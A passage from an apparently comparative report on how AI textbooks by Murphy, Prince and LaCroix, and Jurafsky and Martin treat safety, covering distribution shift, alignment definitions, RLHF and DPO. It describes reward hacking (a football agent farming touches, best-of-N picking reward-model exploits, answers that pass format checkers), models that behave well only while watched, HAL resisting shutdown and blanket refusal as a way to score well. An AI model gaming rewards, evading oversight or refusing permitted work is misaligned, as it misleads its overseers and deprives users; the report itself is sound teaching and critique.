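Suppose 80 per cent of the hospital's patients were under 60 and 20 per cent were older, while at the clinic the shares are 40 and 60 per cent. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5 and older ones a weight of 3. If the classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older ones, its error rate was 8 per cent in the hospital and will be 14 per cent at the clinic. With these weights, engineers can calculate the clinic's error rate and train a better classifier using only the hospital's records.

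The method depends on having enough training examples that resemble the new cases. If only 10 of the hospital's 1,000 patients had been over 60, each would get a weight of 60, and those ten people would account for more than half of the calculation. If there had been none, no weight could make up for their absence. The University of Pennsylvania notes distinguish these situations. When a collection of animal pictures goes from half dogs to nine-tenths dogs, the training data still contain every kind of picture, but they may contain nothing similar when photographs replace clip art.

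Engineers have to detect a shift before they can correct it. Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes adversarial validation, in which an engineer trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance, the inputs have changed. Murphy also covers ways to recognise a single unfamiliar input, and models that can decline to answer. None of these methods will reliably detect concept shift. For example, if doctors change the definition of a disease, the scans stay the same, so engineers need new diagnoses to find out that the model's predictions are now wrong.

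Some distribution shifts happen because people react to the system. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay and those in sneakers tend to default. The lender starts to approve everyone who wears Oxfords. Soon every applicant wears them, but none has become more likely to repay. Reweighting the old data wouldn't help, because the shoes no longer predict repayment. This is roughly what happens in reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward without doing what its designer wanted.

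### Acting on a probability

The clinic still has to decide what to do with its visitor. Murphy's *Advanced Topics* has 40 pages on decisions under uncertainty, including the value of gathering more information before acting. Suppose the loss is 2 for treating a healthy person, 3 for sending an ill person home, and 0.5 for referring anyone to a specialist, who will find the right answer.

| Action | Expected cost if the probability of illness is 0.9 | Expected cost if it is 0.32 |
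|---|---|---|
| Treat | **0.20** | 1.36 |
| Send home | 2.70 | 0.96 |
| Refer | 0.50 | **0.50** |

If the clinic trusts the uncorrected figure, it treats the visitor at once and incurs an average loss of 1.36. With the corrected figure, it would have asked the specialist. That missed consultation is a good reason for readers interested in safety to care about distribution shift. In the hotel example, Robbie consulted Harriet because it was uncertain. A machine that has moved to a new setting may be just as likely to be wrong and yet not ask, because its confidence comes from the old setting.

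The calculation takes the losses as given. If the loss for a missed illness should have been set at 30, the calculation greatly underestimates the expected loss of sending someone home, and more accurate probabilities will not reveal the error. In this respect, Murphy's decision theory is the standard model that Russell and Norvig criticize, though it treats uncertainty about the facts with unusual care.

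The interpretability chapter is more helpful with incomplete objectives. Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a model does and why. Been Kim and Finale Doshi-Velez wrote the 30-page chapter. They argue that designers can test a model directly for what they can write down, but designers usually can't write down everything that matters, so somebody needs to look at how the model reaches its answers.

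Such an inspection exposed a mistake in a well-known medical case. Models trained on the records of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma, because hospitals had treated these patients so intensively that they did better than average. The prediction was accurate for the recorded patients and would have passed an ordinary test on more of the same data. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made it true. Doctors could spot the mistake because one of the models was simple enough to read.

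A plausible explanation that doesn't match what the model computes can also mislead people, and may make a doctor more confident in a bad prediction. Kim and Doshi-Velez therefore also cover how to evaluate explanations, with computational tests and by studying the people who use them.

### From no safety content to 76 pages

The number of pages on safety in *Advanced Topics* depends heavily on how safety is defined. Each row of the table includes the rows above it. The share assumes about 1,200 pages of main text, since the last chapter starts on page 1171. The bookseller's listing gives 1,360 pages for the whole volume.

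| What counts as safety | Pages | Share of main text |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment, reward misspecification and advanced AI | close to 0 | close to 0% |
| The chapter on distribution shift | 36 | 3.0% |
| Calibration, conformal prediction, and Bayesian neural networks on unfamiliar data | 46 | 3.8% |
| The chapter on interpretability | 76 | 6.3% |

Calibration concerns whether events with a predicted probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, if the new data resemble the old.

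Murphy's book has almost no safety content by the narrowest definition, but by the broadest its share is more than four times that of Russell and Norvig. The fairest figure for robustness is the 36 pages on distribution shift, which include adversarial examples. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) lists distribution shift as one of five kinds of accident. Some lecturers also connect the topic to safety. For example, the slides for a robustness lecture in a general deep learning course (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) reproduce the opening of that paper's passage on distribution shift.

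Still, most of the chapter would be equally useful to a shop predicting sales in a new town, and the 2009 collection shows that statisticians studied these problems without any special interest in AI safety. Interpretability is not one of the four kinds of content counted here. Murphy's 30 pages on it are relevant, but counting them would make the book look far more concerned with safety than its chapter titles suggest.

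### A reinforcement learning text under revision

The 2023 book has a 38-page chapter on reinforcement learning but no section on misspecified rewards. Murphy first posted *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* in December 2024. The December 2025 version has about 186 pages of main text, 26 of them in a chapter on language models.

Murphy raises reward hacking in the first chapter, with Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its user forgot to mention constraints such as not killing people. He also describes a football-playing agent that repeatedly touches the ball to earn a bonus, like the racing agent that circles its checkpoint. The remedy is potential-based shaping, a provably safe way to add hints to a reward, which Sutton and Barto mention in their notes. Murphy gives the formula in the main text, within a page of the misspecified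 reward.

For a more general answer to reward hacking, Murphy refers readers to section 6.2.6, "Alignment and the assistance game", which is about a page long. He defines alignment as encouraging an agent to satisfy "one or more human preferences". This definition is loose, because an agent that helped a burglar would satisfy it. He retells Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice and adds the cobra effect, a story that may be a legend, in which a government in India paid for dead cobras to reduce their number and people began to breed them.

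Murphy calls assistance games a "clever solution to this fundamental problem". He explains that, unlike RLHF, they treat the reward as an unknown part of the environment, which gives the machine a reason to ask when it is unsure. The explanation is clear, but "solution" is too generous. Murphy doesn't mention that the machine needs a sound model of how people make mistakes, or that the games are hard to solve at a realistic size. The section also has no equations, although the pages before it are full of derivations.

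Some of those pages deal with the same problem under other names. One way to improve a language model's answers is to generate N of them and keep the one with the highest reward. Murphy notes that performance can get worse as N increases, because the chosen answers stray too far from what the original model would normally write. A simple calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose 1 per cent of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model, and the flaw gives them the highest scores of all. The chance that the winner is one of them is

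1 − 0.99^N

That is about 4 per cent for N = 4, 63 per cent for N = 100 and 99 per cent for N = 500, so more computing power makes the result worse. Murphy describes a common safeguard, a training penalty that grows as the model departs from its original behaviour. He also warns that models trained this way satisfy constraints only on average. Methods that plan at the moment of acting can enforce hard limits, which is one reason roboticists like them.

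Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, gets a mathematical treatment. One language model writes prompts that are meant to provoke unsafe answers, and another tries to answer safely. A fixed reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1, with positive scores for safe ones, and the two models play against each other:

minimise over prompts, maximise over answers: score(prompt, answer)

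At equilibrium, neither model can improve by changing its own strategy. Murphy reports that every answer to the attacker's prompts then scores at least zero, "meaning that the response is safe" (the printed text has "in safe"). But such a score shows that a response is safe only if the reward model is right about what is safe. If the reward model overlooks some kind of harm, the game doesn't reward either model for finding it. A defender could also score well by refusing every request, unless the reward model penalised that. Shortly afterwards, Murphy explains Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but he doesn't apply it to this game.

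The overview has several advantages over the 2023 chapter because Murphy could revise it. He could add a chapter on language models without waiting for a new edition, and refer readers to a 2025 paper on assistance games only months after it appeared. Russell and Norvig's readers may have to wait until about 2030 for similar updates. Murphy was also able to add a warning to chapter 1 that refers readers to a fuller discussion.

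It has changed the balance of the text less. The page on alignment is about 0.5 per cent of the whole, a smaller share than the seven pages in Sutton and Barto, whose book has not changed since 2018. A text that changes often is also harder to teach from. Section numbers change, and students who download it a few months apart may read different things, so a lecturer who assigns section 6.2.6 should say which version she means.

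## Prince: value alignment inside an ethics chapter

Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) makes value alignment the first and longest topic of its ethics chapter, which he wrote with the philosopher Travis LaCroix. They cover much more under that heading than Murphy, whose text on reinforcement learning has about a page on alignment. Their topics include racial bias, secret source code and decisions that nobody can explain. The book has six pages on value alignment, or about one if these topics are excluded.

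### Sixteen pages on ethics

"Deep learning and ethics" is the last of the book's 21 chapters.

| Part of the chapter | Sections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment, including bias, moral decisions by machines, and opacity | 21.1 | 6 |
| Intentional misuse | 21.2 | 2 |
| Other social and professional issues | 21.3 | 2 |
| Case study | 21.4 | 1 |
| The values and responsibilities of scientists | 21.5–21.7 | 3 |
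| Summary and problems | 21.8 | 2 |

The ethics chapter takes up 3.7 per cent of the main text. Its six pages on value alignment make up 1.4 per cent, the same share as all the safety material in the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig. The one page on alignment in general makes up 0.2 per cent.

The part on misuse covers face recognition, weapons, fraud and privacy. In one privacy case, an insurance group released health records without names, and a graduate student identified the governor of Massachusetts's records by comparing them with public voter rolls. The chapter also covers copyright, energy use, jobs and the concentration of power, each in three paragraphs or fewer. According to an interview in RBC Borealis' *Understanding Deep Learning*, Prince had already written blog posts on bias and fairness when he worked for a bank's research institute, which may partly explain the chapter's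 emphasis on present harms.

Students may still read Prince's section on ethics in chapter 1 even if their course leaves out the final chapter. In that section, he encourages lecturers to raise these issues and tells students whose lecturers don't raise them to "lobby your professor".

### What the designer wants and what the model learns

Prince and LaCroix define the value alignment problem in a common way, as ensuring that an AI system's objectives match humanity's values. They argue that this is hard because people struggle to define their values completely, to turn them into an objective for a model, and to make sure that the model learns to pursue that objective.

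In a neural network, the written objective is usually a loss function. A gap between this function and what people really want is an outer alignment problem, and it leaves loopholes that the system can exploit. Prince's example in chapter 21 is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and, as a result, draws many games instead of winning them. Sutton and Barto use almost the same example, so this is well-established advice. Yet in chapter 1, Prince suggests rewarding captures as one of two ways to train a chess program and mentions no drawback to it. He says only that the alternative, a single reward for winning, makes it very hard to work out which moves helped. A student who read only the introduction would probably choose the reward that chapter 21 warns about.

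Inner alignment concerns what happens after the designer has chosen a good loss function. Suppose she trains a robot to find the exit in 1,000 mazes, and its loss is the share of mazes in which it fails. In every maze, the exit is behind a green door. A robot that has learned to look for exits and one that has learned to look for green doors both have a loss of zero, so the loss can't distinguish them. But in a building with a green cupboard, the second robot will go to the cupboard. Prince and LaCroix attribute such failures to unrepresentative training data, or to training that stops short of the best solution.

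Russell and Norvig's comparison with King Midas covers only badly chosen objectives, so it is useful that an introductory book also names the inner alignment problem. But the chapter defines that problem broadly. The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, who were mainly worried about a trained model that plans towards a goal of its own. By Prince and LaCroix's definition, an undertrained spam filter also has an inner alignment problem. More training would fix the spam filter, but it wouldn't fix the robot that heads for green doors unless somebody also changed the mazes.

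Prince and LaCroix also borrow the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between the technical question of how to get values into a model and the normative question of which values to choose. They think reward hacking and safe exploration may have purely technical solutions, though they don't describe any. The normative question may have no single answer, because societies value different things.

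### The machine as an estate agent

LaCroix's own approach to alignment comes from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates a task and an agent is whoever carries it out. Suppose an estate agent earns 2 per cent of the price of a house. Another month of viewings would raise the price by £10,000, of which £9,800 would go to the seller and £200 to the agent. If a month's work costs the agent more than £200, he will recommend the first offer. The seller may accept that offer because he knows the market and she doesn't.

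Prince and LaCroix write that a person who delegates to a machine can face the same conflict, either because the machine's objective is misspecified or because the person lacks information about the machine. They discuss bias and moral decisions by machines as problems with objectives, and transparency and explainability as problems with information.

The chapter describes four stages at which bias can enter a system: the choice of goal, the data, the modelling and the deployment. For example, developers trained PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs of faces, on pictures of mostly white celebrities. When given a blurred portrait of Barack Obama, it produced an image of a white man. This doesn't fit neatly under misspecified objectives, because the goal, a sharp face that matches the blurred one, was arguably reasonable. The fault was in the data, so by the chapter's definitions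 it looks more like an inner alignment problem.

Modelling gives a better example of a value judgement. One criterion of fairness, called separation, requires a program to treat people with the same true outcome alike, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a bank's program flags applicants who seem likely to default on a loan. There are 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second would really default. In both groups the program flags 80 per cent of those who would default and 10 per cent of those who would repay:

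first group: 40 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so 89 per cent are correct

second group: 16 correct flags and 8 wrong ones, so 67 per cent are correct

The program satisfies separation, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the second group. To make flags equally reliable, the bank would have to flag defaulters or repayers at different rates in the two groups, which breaks separation. Prince and LaCroix mention in one sentence that intuitive definitions of fairness can contradict each other, as they do here, and conclude that choosing one takes a value judgement. They also point out that removing race from the data doesn't help much, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal it.

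The chapter distinguishes transparency (knowing the details of how a system works) from explainability (understanding how it reaches its decisions). OpenAI published the architecture of GPT-3 but not its code, training data or learned parameters, and it published none of these for GPT-4. Even full disclosure wouldn't explain a decision that depends on billions of numbers. The LIME method can explain one decision at a time. If a network refuses someone a loan, LIME runs the network on many imaginary applicants who differ slightly from that person. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the imaginary applicants closest to the real one. The formula might show that a smaller debt would have changed the result, though it is reliable only for people very similar to the real applicant.

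The comparison with economics is loose here. The seller loses money because the estate agent has different interests and knows more than she does. If he wanted exactly what she wanted, her ignorance would do no harm. Similarly, a completely secret program can still serve its users perfectly, even though they can't check that it does. Prince and LaCroix come close to this point when they write that missing information "makes it hard to ensure value alignment", which treats opacity as an obstacle to fixing misalignment rather than a form of it.

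### A case study in face analysis

The chapter's most detailed example is a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who claimed that a neural network could detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. One headline put the network's accuracy at 91 per cent.

Prince and LaCroix criticize almost every stage of the work behind "Deep Neural Networks Can Detect Sexual Orientation from Faces". They reply "(They cannot.)" to the title, which was sure to attract headlines. Most of the photographs were of white people, and the labels treated gender and sexuality as fixed. The researchers said the model had found differences in facial structure, but it seems to have picked up on grooming, presentation and lifestyle. The researchers had also taken the photographs and labels from a dating website, which raises questions about privacy. The most obvious use for such a model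 is to persecute gay people in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and it doesn't benefit them anywhere.

The headline's figure would be alarming even if it were true. Suppose that 5 per cent of men are gay and that the model classifies 91 per cent of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men, it would flag 455 who are gay and 855 who are straight, so about two-thirds of the men it exposed to persecution would be straight. A student who knows Bayes' rule could work this out in the same way as the clinic example in the discussion of Murphy, but the chapter does not include such a calculation.

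The example also shows a limit of the comparison with principals and agents. A model that learned hairstyles when its designers wanted facial structure is clearly misaligned. But if a government wanted to find gay people in order to persecute them, a more accurate model would serve it better, and the model would be doing exactly what its principal asked. Prince and LaCroix acknowledge this at the start of the part on misuse, where they say that a system can cause harm even when it functions correctly. Three sections later, however, they describe the whole chapter as being about ways that AI objectives diverge from human values, "unintentionally, or through misuse".

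### One paragraph on existential risk

Prince discusses existential risk in the introduction, 406 pages before the chapter on ethics. He gives it a paragraph of about 110 words, as the last of five concerns, after bias, explainability, weapons and the concentration of power. He argues that the major existential risks, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, all come from technology, and that AI adds new ones. He says people should be "very cautious" about building systems more capable than themselves. At best, such systems would give their owners vast power, and at worst nobody could control them or even understand their motives.

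Prince writes this in his own voice and cites only the physicist Max Tegmark. His tone is gloomier than anything in Russell and Norvig's opening chapter, since even his optimistic case is bad for most people. But he doesn't explain why a capable machine might resist control. Two sentences after the paragraph, he adds that "these concerns are not speculative", because many dubious applications of AI already exist. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that algorithms can be biased, but existing applications are little evidence of whether people will lose control of much more capable machines.

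The main text of Chapter 21 does not discuss existential risk or superintelligence. The closest the chapter comes is a problem on the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Students discuss the motives behind the letter, the reaction to it and what a pause would mean. The suggested reading is a critical reply by Timnit Gebru and others, so students who follow the suggestion will read the critics' case more closely than the letter's. The reply criticised the letter for dwelling on hypothetical dangers and neglecting harm that was already happening.

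Prince and LaCroix say their aim is to start conversations and "not to provide advice on being more ethical", but they give a fair amount of advice. They tell researchers to avoid overstating what their systems can do, to encourage diversity and to involve the communities that their work affects. In chapter 1, Prince encourages readers whose employers have poor values to help change those values or leave. The advice is mostly sensible, so the disclaimer seems unnecessary. They give students very little to discuss about the loss of control, where experts disagree sharply and a conversation would be especially useful.

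### Thirteen questions without a calculation

The chapter ends with 13 problems. In the first, students explain why the usual definition of value alignment is underspecified. This is a good question because Prince and LaCroix open the chapter with a version of that definition. Students might ask whose values count, or what should happen when values conflict. In other problems, they discuss whether militarisation is inevitable, how generative AI will affect artists, and how bias might enter a model that predicts "student success" at a university.

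None of the problems in chapter 21 requires the mathematics of the earlier chapters. Problem 21.2 comes closest, asking students to reformulate Goodhart's law for AI, given that a loss function is only a proxy for what people want. By contrast, the first problem in chapter 20 asks students to calculate the number of possible images per training image.

A lecturer could easily make this one quantitative. Suppose that an engineer scores designs with a proxy equal to their true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves with mean zero and the same spread. Then

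expected true quality = score ÷ 2

A design that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. The harder the engineer searches for a high score, the more the score overstates the design's worth, although in this case the designs keep getting better. A higher score leads to a worse result only when there is something like a loophole, as with the chess program that collects pieces. Students could work this out using the book's appendix on probability.

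The problem about the open letter could be quantitative too, because it asks students to treat AI ethics as a collective action problem. Suppose that each of ten laboratories gains 3 by continuing to train larger models, but also creates a risk equivalent to a loss of 1 for each of the ten. Whatever the others do, a laboratory is better off by 2 if it continues. If they all continue, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, whereas if they all paused, each would have 0. Prince and LaCroix close by appealing to individual scientists to reflect on their work, which doesn't change these incentives, though a binding agreement could. They seem to see the difficulty, since they doubt that the many voluntary codes of AI ethics are effective.

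Two Python notebooks give students some technical practice in reducing bias and explaining decisions. Neither covers misspecified rewards or models that learn the wrong goal.

### How much should "alignment" cover?

LaCroix later expanded the framework into a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). He says in Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025) that he wrote it because he couldn't find a suitable textbook for a course on computing and society, and the existing material was too advanced or scattered across journals. The textbook keeps objectives and information as sources of misalignment and adds a third, several principals who want or know different things. For example, a social network's owners and users delegate tasks to the same system but may disagree about how much user data it should collect.

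There is a good argument for such a broad definition. A bank's program that rejects reliable borrowers and a future system that takes over other people's computers may both be optimizing a poor proxy for what somebody wanted. A student who can spot the first problem has begun to understand the second. Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science who also teaches ethics to computing students, reviewed the book in June 2026. In the review, *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) explains that LaCroix wants to replace vague talk about a machine's "values" with things that people can examine, such as the proxies it uses and the information available about it.

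In practice, LaCroix uses the definition mainly to group present harms together. According to Nyrup, LaCroix considers alignment one of the most pressing issues in AI ethics for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. He puts superintelligence in an appendix and gives AI safety one chapter out of 12. The definition could also link present harms to future risks, but neither of his textbooks does much to link them.

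Nyrup warmly recommends the book and fully accepts its treatment of objectives, which he thinks applies to both existing and future technologies. He is less convinced by its treatment of information. An estate agent knows what he is doing and can hide it, but an AI system may have no information about its own behaviour, so comparing the two risks treating the system too much like a person.

This objection is strong against a program that sorts photographs but weaker against a system that can plan. Economists call it moral hazard when an agent behaves worse because the principal can't observe him. Byrnes fears nearly the same thing from a reinforcement learning agent that behaves well only while its programmers are watching. LaCroix's comparison may therefore work best for advanced systems, which he and Prince discuss least.

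Nyrup's other objection concerns people who never use the technology. He imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for computer chips. Her death is a grave injustice, but it is hard to see as a failure of delegation, since part of the injustice is that nobody gave her a say. He would keep the term "value alignment" for misspecified objectives, as one of several problems that arise when people delegate tasks to machines. He admits that this might be a quibble over words.

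The choice of definition matters in a textbook because the problems have different remedies. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's code and training data, the model would have been more transparent, but its objective would have stayed the same. A more varied set of photographs might have corrected PULSE, but it would not give a capable agent any reason to leave its off switch alone. Students who learn one name for all these problems may expect a solution to one to help with the rest. Nyrup's narrower definition is safer to teach, provided students also learn why a misaligned system is harder to correct when nobody can see how it works.

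LaCroix takes a similar view in his own research. He argues that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication, according to Durham University's *Dr LaCroix's article is published in the Philosophical Studies journal*. This would be a demanding requirement for an assistant like Robbie, which might otherwise try to learn what Harriet wants just by watching her choose hotels. It is hard to say what the requirement would mean for a program that sharpens photographs.

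### A text from the summer of 2023

LaCroix posted a draft of the chapter online in May 2023 and revised it in June, and the book came out that December. By August 2024, Prince had added links to the two notebooks and corrected a few names and citations without changing the argument. udlbook's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2026), a registry entry for the book's code updated in April 2026, still lists the contents as chapters 1 to 21.

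The chapter therefore covers LaCroix's two sources of misalignment from 2023 but not the third, which he added in 2025. The latest GPT model it names is GPT-4. It does not cover RLHF, which could have illustrated both outer and inner alignment. Prince says he would like to write a second edition if the first sells enough copies.

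## Jurafsky and Martin: alignment as a stage of training

Prince leaves out RLHF, a kind of training that helped turn language models into usable chatbots. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) treats it as a normal step in building a language model. In 2025, Jurafsky and Martin used "alignment" to mean this kind of training, a much narrower meaning than LaCroix's or Russell and Norvig's.

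Jurafsky and Martin's book began as a text on subjects such as parsing, speech recognition and machine translation, and the drafts of its unfinished third edition still cover all three. This report includes it because language models are now the most widely used AI systems. The drafts are free online and every release is dated, which makes it easier to see when a topic was added than in a book with a new edition every seven years.

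At least one lecturer already teaches from the drafts. O'Connor's *Instructions and Alignment* (2025), a lecture for a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reproduces the opening of the August 2025 chapter on alignment. Bunescu's *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, a lecture at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, covers the same stages of training and uses one of the same examples, though the stages and the example could both have come from elsewhere.

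### From HAL to post-training

The first two editions (2000 and 2009) have no chapter on safety. Jurafsky and Martin open the second edition with the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL refuses to open the spaceship's doors for the astronaut Dave Bowman. They use it to introduce the idea of a computer that can process human language. The second edition has 1,024 pages, according to the publisher's page for the book (InformIT, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2009).

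Jurafsky and Martin's main addition in the December 2021 draft was part of a chapter on BERT, a model that analyses text but isn't designed to write it. By January 2025 the book had a chapter on alignment. They open that chapter with a quotation about HAL, this time from Bowman, who threatens to disconnect HAL unless it obeys him.

In the August 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin use the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tries to kill the crew. They explain that language models, unlike HAL, have no intentions but can still do harm. A model might, for example, give dangerous medical advice or abuse its users. HAL's situation is close to the one in Russell and Norvig's section on off switches, but Jurafsky and Martin use it to make a milder point.

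| Version | Place in the book | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 edition | None | None |
| January 2025 draft | Chapter 12 | Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning |
| August 2025 draft | Chapter 9 | Post-training: Instruction Tuning, Alignment, and Test-Time Compute |
| August 2026 draft | Chapter 8 | Post-training |
| August 2026 draft | Section 1.10 | Safety and Alignment |

Jurafsky and Martin have moved the chapter on training towards the front and gradually replaced "alignment" in its title with "post-training", a general term for what developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. In August 2026 they moved "alignment" to a section heading in the introduction, next to "safety". They also moved much of an older chapter on language models into the introduction, so some of the text there may be older than its heading.

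The August 2025 chapter has eight pages on learning from preferences and five on instruction tuning. The 2026 section on safety and alignment takes up two of the introduction's roughly 30 pages. Much of that section concerns discrimination, energy use and jobs, so even two pages overstates the coverage of safety and alignment. Expressing these page counts as a share of the whole book would mean little at present, because the chapter on interpretability is half finished and the one on agents doesn't exist yet.

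### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This doesn't teach it to follow instructions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", as if it were continuing a list of requests.

Instruction tuning continues the same word prediction, but on instructions paired with good responses. It can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Bianchi and others, including Jurafsky. The researchers took harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money, used a language model to reword them and write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. Adding just 500 of these examples to a large training set made models substantially less harmful.

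The next stage, preference alignment, uses people's choices between answers. Raters only have to recognise the better answer, not write a good one. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, raters ranked four answers at a time, and each ranking gave six pairs to compare. Developers can also infer preferences from votes on Reddit, or get another language model to choose.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits these choices. Suppose a user asks for a hotel. Answer A recommends a cheap one and scores 2, while answer B recommends a quiet one and scores 1. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

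P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2 − 1))) ≈ 0.73

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss if the rater chose A = −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31

loss if the rater chose B = −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. If 73 per cent of raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than the alternative's. Robbie used the same formula to interpret Harriet's choice between hotels, so fitting a reward model is closely related to the inverse reinforcement learning in Russell and Norvig.

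The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores would leave it unchanged, so the reward model can't learn from a comparison whether either answer is good. Jurafsky and Martin give a real example in which somebody asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes," and the preferred answer claims that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. They point out that this claim is false and that many preferred answers in such datasets are not very good, but say that training on them still seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

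In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model:

score = reward − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, whereas in the hotel example it measured how careless Harriet was. The August 2025 draft prints one version of this formula without the logarithm, although the preceding sentence describes the logarithm correctly. *Post-training*, a later copy of the chapter on a course website, has the corrected formula, so a student using an old download should check the formula there.

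### The shortcut

Running this last step with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, means keeping four models in memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only two, because it does without a separate reward model. Jurafsky and Martin derive it by working backwards. If a model has already reached the best possible score, its probabilities reveal what the reward must have been:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + a constant for the prompt

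The constant is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. But both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so the constant cancels out:

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (change in A − change in B)))

Each "change" is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the raters' choices, with the same kind of loss as before.

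With β = 0.1, the changes must differ by 10 for the formula to give a 73 per cent preference, which means A must become about 22,000 times more likely relative to B. The probabilities of the words in an answer multiply, so making each of 100 words about 10.5 per cent more likely is enough.

Jurafsky and Martin list only advantages of DPO over PPO. DPO also has a disadvantage for safety, because developers have no separate reward model to inspect for mistakes, although they can still calculate the implied reward by comparing the new model with the original. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has a section on DPO's weaknesses and alternatives.

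### What the penalty is for

Jurafsky and Martin explain that without the penalty, training for high rewards based on a fairly small set of preferences would typically make a model forget what it learned in earlier training. Lambert gives another reason in the January 2026 version of his book. The reward is "at best a proxy objective", so a model can optimise it too well, and training needs a way to limit that optimisation.

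The second reason matters more for safety, and the formula shows why. A model that reaches the best possible score writes each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The table applies this to two cases in which one answer's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's. In the first, the answers are the two hotel recommendations, which the original model was equally likely to give. In the second, the reward model overrates a kind of bad answer that the original model gave only once in 1,000 times.

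| β | Cheap hotel (50% before training) | Bad answer (0.1% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 96% |

Jurafsky and Martin say that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the model would give the bad answer almost every time. A real model chooses among far more than two answers and may never reach the best possible score, so the effect is usually weaker in practice. Still, the example shows that a penalty of typical size won't necessarily stop a model from exploiting a mistake in its reward.

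The hotel column shows what can happen to people in the minority. Before training, the model recommended each hotel half the time. Afterwards it nearly always recommends the cheap one, although 27 per cent of raters wanted the quiet one. Harriet will get a cheap room unless she says she cares about noise. The reward model represented a disagreement between people as a mild preference that everybody shares, and the optimiser then turned that preference into an almost fixed recommendation.

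### Errors the drafts mention and omit

In the August 2025 chapter, Jurafsky and Martin acknowledge that the reward model is a "noisy surrogate" for the true reward. "Noisy" understates the problem, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. The chapter has headings for the limitations of preference-based learning and for evaluating the resulting models, but no text under either.

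Lambert's book has a seven-page chapter on over-optimisation, about 4 per cent of its main text. The chapter covers proxy objectives, models that refuse too many requests, and the role of RLHF in misalignment. Lambert also warns in the introduction that RLHF can produce length bias. An undergraduate survey can't spend as long on RLHF as a specialist book, but the one clause about a noisy surrogate leaves out the main way the method goes wrong.

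In the August 2026 introduction, Jurafsky and Martin quote Goodhart's law and apply it to automatic measures of translation quality, such as counting how many words a translation shares with a human one. They warn that developers who tune their systems to such a measure may end up with worse translations than the score suggests. A learned reward has the same weakness, but they don't mention it there.

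Jurafsky and Martin also give a good example of reward misspecification, without calling it one. In a newer kind of training, a program checks each answer automatically. This works well for arithmetic, but for other tasks the program often checks only the form of the answer and, as they note, not whether the content is correct. One of their sample prompts asks whether the government made up the moon landing, and requires the answer to include "My answer is yes", "My answer is no" or "My answer is maybe". A model that gave the false reply "My answer is yes" would pass. Another prompt asks for an essay on aluminium cans with three keywords and more than 30 sentences, which a model could satisfy by repeating one sentence 31 times.

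The August 2025 chapter lists where the preference data come from but doesn't discuss what to do when raters disagree. In 2026 Jurafsky and Martin call alignment "a very underspecified concept" and ask whose needs and values it refers to and what happens if they conflict, but they don't answer these questions.

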